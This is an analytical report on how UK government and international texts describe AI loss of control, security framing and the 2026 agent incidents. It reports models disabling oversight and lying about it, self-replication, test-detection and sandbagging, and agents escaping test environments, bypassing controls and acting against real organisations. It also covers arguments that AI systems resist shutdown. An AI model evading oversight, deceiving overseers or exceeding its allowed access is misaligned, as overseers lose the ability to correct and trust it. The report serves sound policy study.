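The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which summarises two years of tests on more than 30 models, is the best evidence about the institute. The institute published no such overview under its old name, so a strict before-and-after comparison is impossible. The report can still be compared with the new remit and with two texts that the UK government published on the same day as the report, the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) and a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

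| Subject | Share of the report's 25 figures | Factsheet | Press release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | 5 | A testing area | A headline finding |
| Cyber | 3 | A testing area; a threat that security agencies address | A headline finding, and again under "pace of change" |
| Loss of control | 2 | Mentioned once, as a research topic | Not named |
| Societal effects | 6 | "Human influence" | Absent |

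The other nine figures cover safeguards, AI agents, open-source models and an overview. Counting figures is a crude measure, but it doesn't suggest that the institute limited itself to weapons and hacking after its name changed. Societal effects have the most figures of any subject. The institute reported, for instance, that a third of 2,028 people in a British survey had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and that larger models were more persuasive. As one would expect from the new remit, bias and discrimination are not among the subjects covered, and the institute also set aside "more diffuse economic or environmental effects".

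On misuse, the institute mainly reported measurements. Models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in late 2023 to 50 per cent. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. The institute called none of this catastrophic and used the word only for loss of control, which "in a worst-case scenario" could be "catastrophic, irreversible", a possibility that "many experts" take seriously. Britain's main discussion paper of 2023 had also used the word only for loss of control.

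The institute also reported test results on loss of control. On simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, the best success rate rose from under 5 per cent in early 2023 to over 60 per cent by the summer of 2025, though the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, and found none in which a model reasoned openly about doing so. It said its monitors could have missed some cases and that a few models had detected that they were being tested and behaved differently.

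In the press release, officials turned these qualified results into a reassurance that no tested model had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". They also described the increase in the time testers needed to break a model's safeguards, from ten minutes to over seven hours, as a "roughly 40-fold improvement". The UK AI Security Institute's figure came from two models and from biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas, and the institute stressed that progress elsewhere was uneven. The institute also included the self-replication results among its own five headline findings. The narrowing to cyber, software and laboratory science, ten months after the renaming, therefore happened much more in the government's publicity than in the institute's research.

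### The argument for security language

People who worry about catastrophic risk have their own reasons to prefer the vocabulary of security. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The worst harms from AI are mostly new versions of dangers that states already treat as security priorities.
2. States have agencies, money and legal powers for dealing with such dangers.
3. Describing AI risk as a security matter therefore wins support and resources that other descriptions would not.
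4. Measures that a state takes for its own security usually make other countries safer too.
5. So anyone who wants to reduce catastrophic AI risk should describe it in security terms.

*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a report by the American national security think tank CNAS, supports the first premise by describing many catastrophic AI risks as variants of established priorities such as biological attack, nuclear escalation and financial meltdown. But a market crash caused by trading software may have no attacker, and only one of the report's four sources of catastrophic risk is what new capabilities allow people to do. The others are technical failures, including loss of control; the use of AI in complex systems whose operators trust it too much; and careless development under competitive pressure. The report also singles out China as an especially likely origin of AI catastrophes, citing accidents,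 poor crisis management and censorship, though this could easily be mistaken for a warning about a Chinese attack. The premise is true of biological and cyber misuse but much less true of dangers without an adversary.

The second premise is the safest. The British institute could immediately draw on the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence ministry's scientists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that using existing state institutions is an easier first step than building international ones, and they point out that states gave up biological weapons programmes for national reasons before they negotiated a treaty banning them.

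The survival of the American centre is some evidence for the third. The administration rejected the word "safety" but kept the testing body and gave it a security remit. The security vocabulary may have saved it, or the AI companies may have wanted a single office to deal with. Even if the premise is right, the support goes to the harms on the list. An official who has justified a budget by citing the risk of bioweapons will struggle to spend it on discrimination, and the British government ruled that out in advance.

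The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* raises a different worry, that the partnership with defence scientists signals a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, where the AI's own vulnerabilities would endanger the country. The British press release describes the partnership only as a way to assess risks, so AI Now is predicting where it might lead.

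Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the measure. If a country makes its companies screen orders for dangerous DNA or protect their models from theft, everyone benefits. But security language can also justify a race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Such a programme would speed up development of the systems most relevant to loss of control. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider a scenario in which a state bombs a rival's data centres to stop it from gaining an insurmountable lead. They prefer the risk frame but warn that it can make insecurity feel permanent.

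Secrecy is a problem even where all four premises hold. Some of it is sensible, as when the British institute withholds the details of its most dangerous tests to prevent misuse. But *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI and declined to release it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the framework covers loss of control.

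The objection that a security remit hides risks without an adversary has been somewhat weaker since the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of their test environments. NIST has since published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, as well as more conventional draft guidance on how much AI helps people who would misuse it. In October, the UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned of risks "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". The two governments had by then dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, but they were working on accidents inside the laboratories.

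## Loss of control: how official texts explain it

Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government described its two priority risks in a short item each. The item on misuse said that a "bad actor" could use AI for biological or cyber attacks and that people may die. The other item concerned loss of control over "advanced systems that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions". It didn't say who would be responsible, give an example or describe the consequences, and a newcomer couldn't have learned from it how people might lose control of a computer program.

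The fullest official explanation is in the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025). It defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. In a loss-of-control scenario, one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that work on the subject often doesn't include such a definition or explain exactly what people would lose. It also argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

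### Passive loss: handing over decisions

Passive loss of control begins when an organisation lets AI make certain decisions because it is cheaper than the staff or does the job better. The staff should still check these decisions, but the AI may make them too fast for the staff to keep up, or nobody may be able to follow how it reached them.

Staff may also stop checking because they trust the system. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount evidence against them. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI help. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when this took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Skills can also fade, and in one clinical study doctors were about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working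 with it.

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* notes that competition may lead companies and governments to delegate more to AI than they would otherwise choose to. For example, if one company lets AI adjust its prices every second, a rival that waits for a manager to approve each change will lose business.

In its main discussion paper of October 2023, the UK government added a reason this might be hard to reverse. It said that restoring human control becomes more expensive as production comes to depend on AI, and that removing AI could be risky if it has changed complex systems. Officials compared this to climate change, which is hard to stop even though many people can see it happening. This explanation does not involve AI systems deceiving or resisting people.

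The evidence is better for the earlier steps than for the last one. The UK government cited recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnosed American patients. Organisations kept using such systems because they were cheaper than people or at least as good. These examples show that organisations tolerate flawed systems, but not that anyone tried to withdraw one and failed.

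### Active loss: systems that undermine oversight

According to the UK government's main paper, an AI system can actively reduce human control only if it is both disposed to do so and capable of succeeding against countermeasures.

A person may deliberately make an AI system disposed to undermine human control. They could be motivated by terrorism, a wish to protect the system from interference, or a belief that AI should succeed humanity. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* quotes a founding figure of modern machine learning who argued that "we should not resist succession". The report warns that one motivated person with a sufficiently capable system might be enough to cause a loss of control if safeguards are weak. Most discussions, however, focus on misalignment, in which training gives a system a goal that nobody intended and that human control would obstruct.

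The relevant capabilities include deception, long-term planning, and a model's ability to recognise tests and copy itself to other computers. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Because of that instruction, the tests are weak evidence of what models would do unprompted, but they show that the models were capable of this behaviour.

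In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues added a third condition, the environment in which people deploy the system. The relevant factors are how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

Words such as "deception" and "scheming" make active loss of control sound like a plot by a conscious machine. Both editions of the international report include a note that they define these capabilities by observable behaviour and do not assume AI systems are sentient. Shorter official accounts tend to use the same words without this note.

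### When loss of control would be catastrophic

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* explains that losing control of a system need not be catastrophic, giving the example of computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. The UK government wrote in 2023 that for the risk to be catastrophic, AI systems would need some control over systems with significant impacts, such as military or financial ones. AI systems might gain this control themselves, or people might give it to them.

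The Government Office for Science was more demanding in the summary of Annex A, *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023). To pose an existential threat, which the annex defines as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse, AI systems would have to outpace mitigations, gain control over critical systems and be able to avoid shutdown. Later in Annex A, however, the scientists set out three possible pathways to catastrophic or existential harm:

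- **Misalignment:** a highly autonomous system pursues its goals in a way that harms people and avoids correction.
- **Single point of failure:** one company gains such a lead that its model underlies many key systems, which then fail in unexpected ways.
- **Overreliance:** people give AI more and more control over critical systems until they are "irreversibly dependent" on technology they don't fully understand.

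Only misalignment requires a system that can avoid shutdown, but someone who read just the summary would think that every existential threat does.

The two British papers also differ on what loss of control includes, although the government published them on the same day. The main paper treats the gradual handover of decisions as one of two factors that contribute to loss of control, while Annex A lists overreliance and loss of control as separate categories of risk.

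None of these texts describes in detail how loss of control would lead to mass death. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* says that researchers have laid out such pathways only "in broad strokes". This gap is significant because someone could accept every earlier step of the argument and still doubt that the result would be a disaster.

### Four explanations compared

The table applies this report's six questions to the British papers, the Bletchley Declaration, the first international report and *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*. The last is a speech that Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave on 16 October 2025.

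| Question | British papers, October 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | International report, January 2025 | MI5 speech, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity word | "Permanent and catastrophic"; "existential" in Annex A | "Serious, even catastrophic" | "Marginalisation or extinction of humanity" | "Harm" |
| Cause | People hand over decisions; AI systems reduce human control | "Unintended issues of control"; poorly understood capabilities | Delegation under competition; misalignment; deliberate instructions | AI systems that "may evade" oversight |
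| Attribution | "Some experts" and "many experts" | The signatories | "Some experts" | McCallum, speaking for MI5 |
| Hedge | "Hypothetical and hotly disputed" | "May arise" | "Hypothetical"; expert opinion "varies greatly" | "Potential future risks"; not "Hollywood" |
| Remedy | More research | Better understanding of the risks, urgently | Early work on technical safety, testing and governance | Security agencies and the AI Security Institute think ahead |
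| Main omission | How training produces unintended goals | Gradual handover; why AI would conflict with human intent | A detailed route to catastrophe | Any mechanism; the developers |

McCallum and the governments at Bletchley gave warnings in their own voice but explained little. The two longer texts give substantive explanations but attribute the worry to experts. Twenty-eight governments can agree on a danger more easily than on how it would come about, and a speech has less room for explanation than a report. But the public is much more likely to hear a short warning than to read a long explanation.

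In the declaration published by the UK government, the signatories gave one partial reason for both misuse and "unintended issues of control", which was that AI's capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". This explains why a system might surprise its makers, but not why it would work against them. The word "unintended" also excludes cases where someone deliberately releases an uncontrollable system.

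In 2026 Bengio and colleagues narrowed the international report's treatment of loss of control by moving passive loss to a footnote. The footnote refers readers to a section on human autonomy where similar scenarios are "partly discussed", but that section is mostly about critical thinking, automation bias and AI companions. The change follows researchers' interests, since according to the 2025 edition active, unintentional loss received the most attention and passive loss particularly little study. Still, it moves the scenario that most resembles ordinary government business out of the section on loss of control, where officials would look for it. Other researchers have kept both forms together, as in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda whose definition of loss of control includes passively ceding control.

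McCallum raised loss of control near the end of his speech, after terrorism, Russia, Iran and China. He first described AI as a tool for terrorists, hostile states and MI5's own investigators. After a century of out-innovating "human – sometimes inhuman – adversaries", he said, the service also had to consider "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". This contrast presents autonomous AI as another adversary. He then added that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" but could still cause it, which is the central idea of misalignment. He didn't explain how this could happen.

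He also said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", because of the risk of hype, but he didn't offer another scenario instead. Insurance Journal (2025) still reported the speech alongside tech leaders' warnings of a "Terminator" future. According to the House of Lords Library, a Conservative peer, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, quoted the words about evading control in his question for a debate in January 2026 but left out the reference to Hollywood. The Library's briefing for the debate included it.

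### Why training can produce unintended goals

The British papers describe misalignment as an unsolved problem without explaining how it arises. Developers train a modern AI model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the score only approximates what they want. Without that explanation, many readers will assume that a program does what its programmers wrote.

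The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes a study in which people under time pressure rated an AI system's summaries. The summaries became more convincing but less accurate, and often included invented quotations that the raters took for real. Nobody had asked for fabrication, but the ratings rewarded it, a problem researchers call goal misspecification.

A system can also draw the wrong lesson from correct feedback, like the agent that kept returning to the coin's old spot. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* compares a more worrying version to a dog that is scolded for jumping on the sofa and may learn to stay off it only when its owner is at home. An AI system that can recognise when people are observing it could, in principle, learn to behave well only then, and tests would not reveal the problem.

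The 2025 edition found little evidence that wrong generalisation was then a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI, and it said human feedback had substantially reduced some unwanted behaviour, such as offensive outputs. It also cited evidence that, at least in some contexts, more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit mistakes in the feedback they receive.

### Why developers may be unable to switch a system off

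Developers can switch off most AI systems. This might change, the argument goes, because a system usually can't achieve its goal if someone shuts it down. Avoiding shutdown is therefore useful for almost any goal, even if the system doesn't fear death. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* illustrates this with a hypothetical system whose only goal is to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead."

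Bengio and colleagues dropped the coffee example and the discussion of the mathematics behind it in 2026. They say only that a misaligned system might resist shutdown to continue pursuing its goal. In the 2025 edition, they had also acknowledged that the argument is limited because some of the key mathematical models falsely assume that every possible way of generalising from training is equally likely, and because nobody can yet directly observe an AI system's "goals".

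Operators would still shut down a system that resisted unless something prevented them from acting in time. They might not notice what the system was doing if it hid its actions. They might switch off one copy while others ran elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that in at least one laboratory study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. They add that models could not reliably complete key steps of this process in the real world, such as passing cloud computing companies' identity checks. Finally, operators might be unwilling to stop a system that runs a hospital or a payment network.

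Experts who spoke to the Government Office for Science in 2023 disagreed about whether developers could build reliable shutdown systems, according to Annex A. The dispute was partly about whether models would develop the goal of avoiding shutdown, and partly about how autonomous and containable they would be. Some experts also thought it likely that future models could manipulate people into doing physical tasks for them. Official summaries that mention systems "evading" control leave out this dispute, so readers can't tell which part of the claim is in doubt.

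### Why a gradual handover counts

Passive loss can look like ordinary automation, which people choose for its benefits. It counts as loss of control because control includes the ability to adjust or halt a system. A government that can't stop using a system without halting pension payments has lost much of that ability, even though the off switch works. Each department may have had good reasons to automate its own decisions, without anyone deciding that the state as a whole should depend on AI.

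Handing over decisions also makes active loss easier. The UK government noted in its main paper that AI systems could more easily gain influence if people had already given them a lot. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), a survey of the competing concepts, distinguishes a quick, overt takeover from small weaknesses that accumulate until a trigger causes loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than all at once.

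Dependence on a system becomes loss of control only when people can neither do without the system nor correct it. No country can do without its electricity grid, but engineers understand the grid and can adjust it while it runs, so the concept does not cover it. An official who explained this distinction would avoid alarming people about every automated service.

### No shared definition

The British government commissioned research on loss of control from RAND Europe, a research organisation, according to the House of Lords Library. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) appeared 21 months after Britain made loss of control one of its two summit priorities. It found that governments and others "lack a common framework to analyse and respond to" the risk. There was no consensus on which capabilities could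 lead to loss of control or which warning signs were best, and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. The report recommended that governments work with developers and others to establish "a clear, shared definition".

Somani and colleagues use their own definition of loss of control: situations in which human oversight doesn't adequately restrain a general-purpose AI that acts autonomously, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. The definition depends on the potential harm and leaves out whether people can regain control.

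The international report (Bengio et al., 2026), by contrast, replaced "no clear path to regaining control" in its definition with a requirement that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) welcomes this wording as limiting the term to catastrophic and existential cases, but the definition also covers less harmful ones. A program that copied itself endlessly but did little damage would meet the definition if nobody could delete it.

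Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, found that some existing definitions of loss of control implicitly include failures that already occur, while others are limited to highly advanced or even superintelligent AI. It therefore reviewed 130 works and extracted 12 concrete scenarios. Its *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts cases by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard the consequences are to stop). *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises the three resulting degrees: deviation, which is low on both measures; bounded loss of control, which is severe but possible to stop; and strict loss of control, which is both severe and persistent.

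Three invented cases illustrate these differences. In the first, trading software causes a market crash, and the exchange suspends trading within the hour. In the second, a ministry no longer understands its automated decisions on benefits and has dismissed the staff who used to make them. In the third, an AI agent exceeds its instructions for an hour before an engineer stops it. The table assumes that all the software is general-purpose AI. Most existing trading programs are not, so the international report and RAND Europe would exclude them.

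| Case | International report, 2025 | International report, 2026 | RAND Europe | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market crash | No, because the exchange regains control | No, for the same reason | Yes, if the consequences could be catastrophic | Bounded, if the damage is severe |
| Ministry | Yes, as passive loss, if there is no clear way back | Unclear; a footnote sets passive loss aside | Only if the consequences could be catastrophic | No category, if the harm is persistent but mild |
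| Agent | No | No; at most a present-day malfunction | Only if the consequences could be catastrophic | Deviation, or bounded if the damage is severe |

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that people can lose control without AI gaining any, and the market crash is the best example. For an hour, neither people nor the software control the market. An official who thinks of loss of control as a takeover would classify the crash as a financial accident, and the finance ministry would probably deal with it. That may be the right response, but then no count of AI control failures would include the crash.

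Official language is least suited to the ministry case. The case involves no deception, resistance or sudden event, and the harm may be thousands of wrong decisions that nobody can explain or correct. Even so, the decisions might be better on average than the former staff's. Whether the ministry has lost control depends on whether it could rebuild the old process without too much expense or disruption, which it may not know until it tries.

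Incidents involving AI agents matter most for public statements because they are the most likely to occur and to make the news. Bengio and colleagues explicitly distinguish loss of control from unintended behavior by present-day systems. After such an incident, a minister using their definition could truthfully say that no loss of control had occurred, while an official using Apollo's scale could truthfully report a minor one. Governments still had no common definition when agents broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026.

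## Reported incidents and self-improving AI: the British shift of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, British ministers described loss of control as something that might happen. In his 2025 letter about the renamed institute, Kyle wrote that "we must consider the possibility" of risks from the models themselves. When an MP asked in May 2026 what ministers were doing to ensure responsible AI development, Kanishka Narayan named the AI Security Institute, an industry of firms that check AI systems, and "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. Point-of-use rules apply when, for example, a hospital adopts an AI tool. They do not cover models that are still being developed or tested, which is when the incidents of the following months happened.

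Narayan was then a junior minister. In July the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the technology department and made Narayan the first AI minister to attend cabinet, according to *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026). Narayan's statement on the incidents therefore came from the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government.

### Statement HCWS314

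On 7 September Narayan told Parliament in written statement HCWS314 that AI agents had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended". OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had all reported cases over the summer. In different cases, agents had got round technical controls, reached real systems their operators had not meant them to reach, coordinated with one another and tried to get people to act for them.

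In the statement, Narayan first stressed how little people had to do with what happened. Operators set a task and left the agent to work for hours or days, and its approach "was decided by the agent alone". He then put the incidents "in context". All of them arose in testing or development, sometimes after staff had set up environments wrongly or deliberately lowered safeguards. He wrote that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents".

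The first part describes something close to active loss of control, while the second describes a lapse that competent engineers could have avoided. Narayan used the statement's firmest estimate, "almost certainly", for the reassurance. His warning about the future was conditional, saying that if capabilities advanced faster than the techniques for controlling them, this "could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security".

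Near the end he added that the risk was "not confined to those with weak or no defences", since the affected organisations had all met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions. This seems to conflict with the earlier reassurance, and Narayan didn't reconcile the two. Perhaps the standards fall short of best practice, in which case governments should raise them. Or perhaps the reassurance was about the laboratories that ran the agents, and the later remark was about the organisations the agents reached.

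A few days before the statement, the chair of the Commons science committee had asked Narayan in a letter, published by UK Parliament, whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. In the statement, Narayan offered money, guidance and a possible strengthening of cyber security codes. He announced no new legal duty for AI developers and did not discuss the voluntary commitments.

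He also avoided the phrase "loss of control", although the government was funding a project called the Loss of Control Observatory. The observatory logged over 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). It counts reports of systems lying or ignoring instructions as well as escaping users' control, so many of its cases may be mild, and some of the increase may come from wider use of agents or closer attention to them. Still, the state-funded observatory was reporting hundreds of loss-of-control incidents a month, while the minister's statement described some preventable incidents in testing.

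### An autumn of doubt

In late September a former Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*, asked Narayan about this at the Labour Party conference. Narayan replied that such worries had to be taken seriously when they came from inside the laboratories, but that he was "much more focused" on cyberattacks, biochemical risks and models that go beyond their instructions. He said the "logical loops" required to turn these into an existential question were "quite significant and severe". A few days later he called for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", though the headline of PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) indicates that he thought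 there was too much of the latter.

AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported that the Cabinet Office responded to the same warnings by calling its own institute the "best-funded, best-resourced" in the world. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, went further and proposed a treaty on superintelligence. He wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD that opinion ranged from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype" ahead of the companies' share sales, and that governments should step in either way.

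Campaigners focused more narrowly on recursive self-improvement. On 24 September, during the UN General Assembly, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged governments to limit it. Four days later, Brakel (2026) made the same demand for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, which responded to a joint statement by heads of state. The British prime minister raised the issue two months later.

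### What recursive self-improvement adds

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human direction. It starts with ordinary automation, when a company lets its model write code and run experiments because that is faster than waiting for staff. The next model arrives sooner and is better at research, so the company gives it more of the work. In the full version, people no longer direct the process at all. A laboratory whose researchers supervise thousands of agents has automated a great deal but has not reached that point.

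The idea connects misalignment with the gradual handover of decisions to AI, two dangers that the main British paper of 2023 had listed as separate factors. Researchers who delegate more work to AI can check a smaller share of the results. If a model has an unintended goal or a hidden flaw, it could pass this on to its successor or weaken the tests that should catch it. People could start to lose control before they put such a system in charge of an army or a bank, because the first decisions they hand over are the ones about how to build AI.

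It also gives the risk a rough date. The 2023 paper called loss of control hypothetical and covered no fixed period. By late 2026 officials had figures they could track. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the institute's letter to Burnham, Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI reported that each of its researchers directed agents that did almost six eight-hour days of work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year.

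These figures aren't enough to predict the year when people will no longer be part of the process. They come from the companies, and "led" could mean different things. Some stages of research may also be hard to speed up, such as long experiments on scarce chips.

METR's estimate of the pace is more independent, but the blog left out its qualifications. In a letter to a Commons committee on 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that METR had found the company was likely improving its models at "around twice the rate" seen between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding covered well-specified tasks, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's role in research, "with substantial uncertainty". The blog said models were improving about twice as fast because of AI. White also conceded that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

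### From the institute's letter to the headlines

The directors of the AI Security Institute, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), signed the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (AI Security Institute, 2026), dated 29 November. They wrote that there are "no known methods" for making a model reliably do what its developers want, and "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can ensure the safety of more capable systems. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes these central judgements.

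Both sentences concern what nobody can yet show, as did the 2023 finding that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat. But in 2023 the Government Office for Science was discussing a threat that many of its experts thought highly unlikely, whereas in 2026 the directors were discussing whether safeguards would work on systems that companies were already building. Neither sentence predicts a disaster, but the lack of proof that safeguards would work is a reason for caution.

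Burnham gave evidence the next day to the Liaison Committee, the group of Commons committee chairs that questions the prime minister. The accompanying press release, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), contains two versions of his warning. In the account of his evidence, it "looks like we could be approaching" a moment when AI development involves little or no human input. In his quoted statement, he says without either hedge that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point", and uses "could" only to describe what the future systems might do.

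The press office also wrote that frontier models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected". This is probably an exaggeration, since the government's own scientists had written in 2023 that some experts expected artificial general intelligence soon.

Most headline writers were more careful than Downing Street. PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) both kept "could". Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) added "soon" and made a broader claim by referring to systems that "operate" without control instead of systems that build themselves. Faisal's headline dropped the hedge.

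Few readers could have checked these versions against the letter at first, because GOV.UK published the letter ten minutes after the press release, and PoliticsHome published its story before either.

Burnham also told the committee that AI had apparently assisted a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. The press release used cautious wording, stating that investigations were continuing and that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI tools. An attack of that kind is misuse and is not evidence of whether AI systems will escape their developers' control, but because the announcement covered both subjects, a reader could easily take the attack as a first instance of the tipping point.

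### Narayan on extinction

Narayan gave radio interviews on 2 December, and reports differed in how strongly they worded his concern. The Press Association's story, Lynch's (2026) *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*, uses "says" in its headline, but its text has the weaker "has suggested he is worried about the possibility". Powell's (2026) *Ai Apocalypse*, which retells a newspaper column, quotes him as "incredibly worried". According to a Taiwanese report, 蕃新聞's *英國人工智慧部長憂AI致人類滅絕 建議民眾開兩個帳戶防駭* (2026), he spoke to Times Radio and BBC Radio 4 and also suggested that people consider opening a second bank account, as he had done, in case hackers used AI to break into financial systems.

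Nine weeks earlier he had emphasized the "logical loops". The two positions are compatible, because a person can think that a disaster requires many unlikely steps and still worry a great deal about it, but his emphasis had reversed. The institute's letter may have changed his mind, he may have been following the prime minister, or he may have answered candidly when an interviewer raised "extinction". The press reports do not show which explanation is correct.

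Narayan went further than Rishi Sunak, who in 2023 had quoted other people's warning of extinction, by describing a worry of his own. But the only precaution for ordinary people that the reports attribute to him was against bank fraud, which is sensible but addresses a different problem.

The table applies the first four of this report's questions to the sequence.

| Question | HCWS314, 7 September | Institute's letter, 29 November | Press release, 30 November | Narayan's interviews, 2 December |
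|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity word | "Significant risk" to public safety and national security | "Significant limitations" in safety methods | "Huge risks"; "dangerous tipping point" | Human extinction |
| Cause | Capable agents without strong enough controls | No known way to ensure that models do as developers intend | AI that improves itself without human direction | AI; press reports give no mechanism |
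| Attribution | Narayan, for the government | Two named directors, partly using companies' figures | Burnham, after talks with the institute and company heads | Narayan, as his own worry |
| Hedge | "Almost certainly" preventable; future risk conditional | "No reliable evidence" that techniques will suffice | "Could be approaching", then "is approaching" | "Possibility" |

The wording became more severe within three months, but the explanations did not improve as much. The press release describes how people might lose control of AI, but not what would happen to them afterwards. The word "extinction" appeared two days later, without an explanation of how losing control could lead to it.

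### Four guardrails and a Manchester Compact

Burnham's remedy was mainly international. During Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, he wants member countries to agree a "Manchester Compact", named after the city that will host their summit. It would rest on four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
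3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

A company could start doing the second and third tomorrow. The first is much harder, because the institute's directors had just said that nobody knows how to ensure it. It could serve as a goal for researchers. Read strictly, it could also mean that companies must not build systems that fail the test, but the Prime Minister's Office did not draw that conclusion. The fourth combines a rule about misuse with a goal for public opinion, which a government could achieve by making AI safer or simply by reassuring people.

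None of the four limits the pace of self-improvement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed legislation that would, as White pointed out to the committee, and so was asking for a more specific restriction than the British prime minister.

At home, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also cited £500 million from the Budget for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. He asked AI companies to be "transparent and responsible". The bill he promised to pass imposes duties on essential services, data centres and IT providers, but the press release mentions no equivalent duties for training frontier models.

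### "Rogue" agents

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of 4 August calls the behaviour of the Institute's own test agents "unsanctioned". In 10 of the 122 times that staff ran one cyber security challenge, an agent took action against real people and organisations. Neither the report's title nor Narayan's HCWS314 uses the word "rogue", whereas the US Senate subcommittee that heard Painter's testimony in September called its hearing "Rogue AI".

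In ordinary speech, a rogue is someone who knows the rules and breaks them. Calling software "rogue" suggests that it has a will of its own. The word can also shift blame, as when a bank speaks of a "rogue trader" to mean that the employee was at fault rather than the bank. "Unsanctioned" means only that nobody authorised the action.

The word "rogue" need not imply disobedience, since people also talk about rogue waves. It is short, and it distinguishes these incidents from a crash or a leak by conveying that the agents pursued a task by means nobody had given them. Avoiding it also doesn't keep human terms out of the descriptions, since Narayan wrote that some models "continued to believe" they were in a simulation.

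Who bears responsibility matters more than the adjective. Narayan said the incidents occurred because capable models "were operating without sufficiently robust controls". Somebody chose to run them that way, and his explanation would have been clearer if he had said who.

### Were they ordinary security failures?

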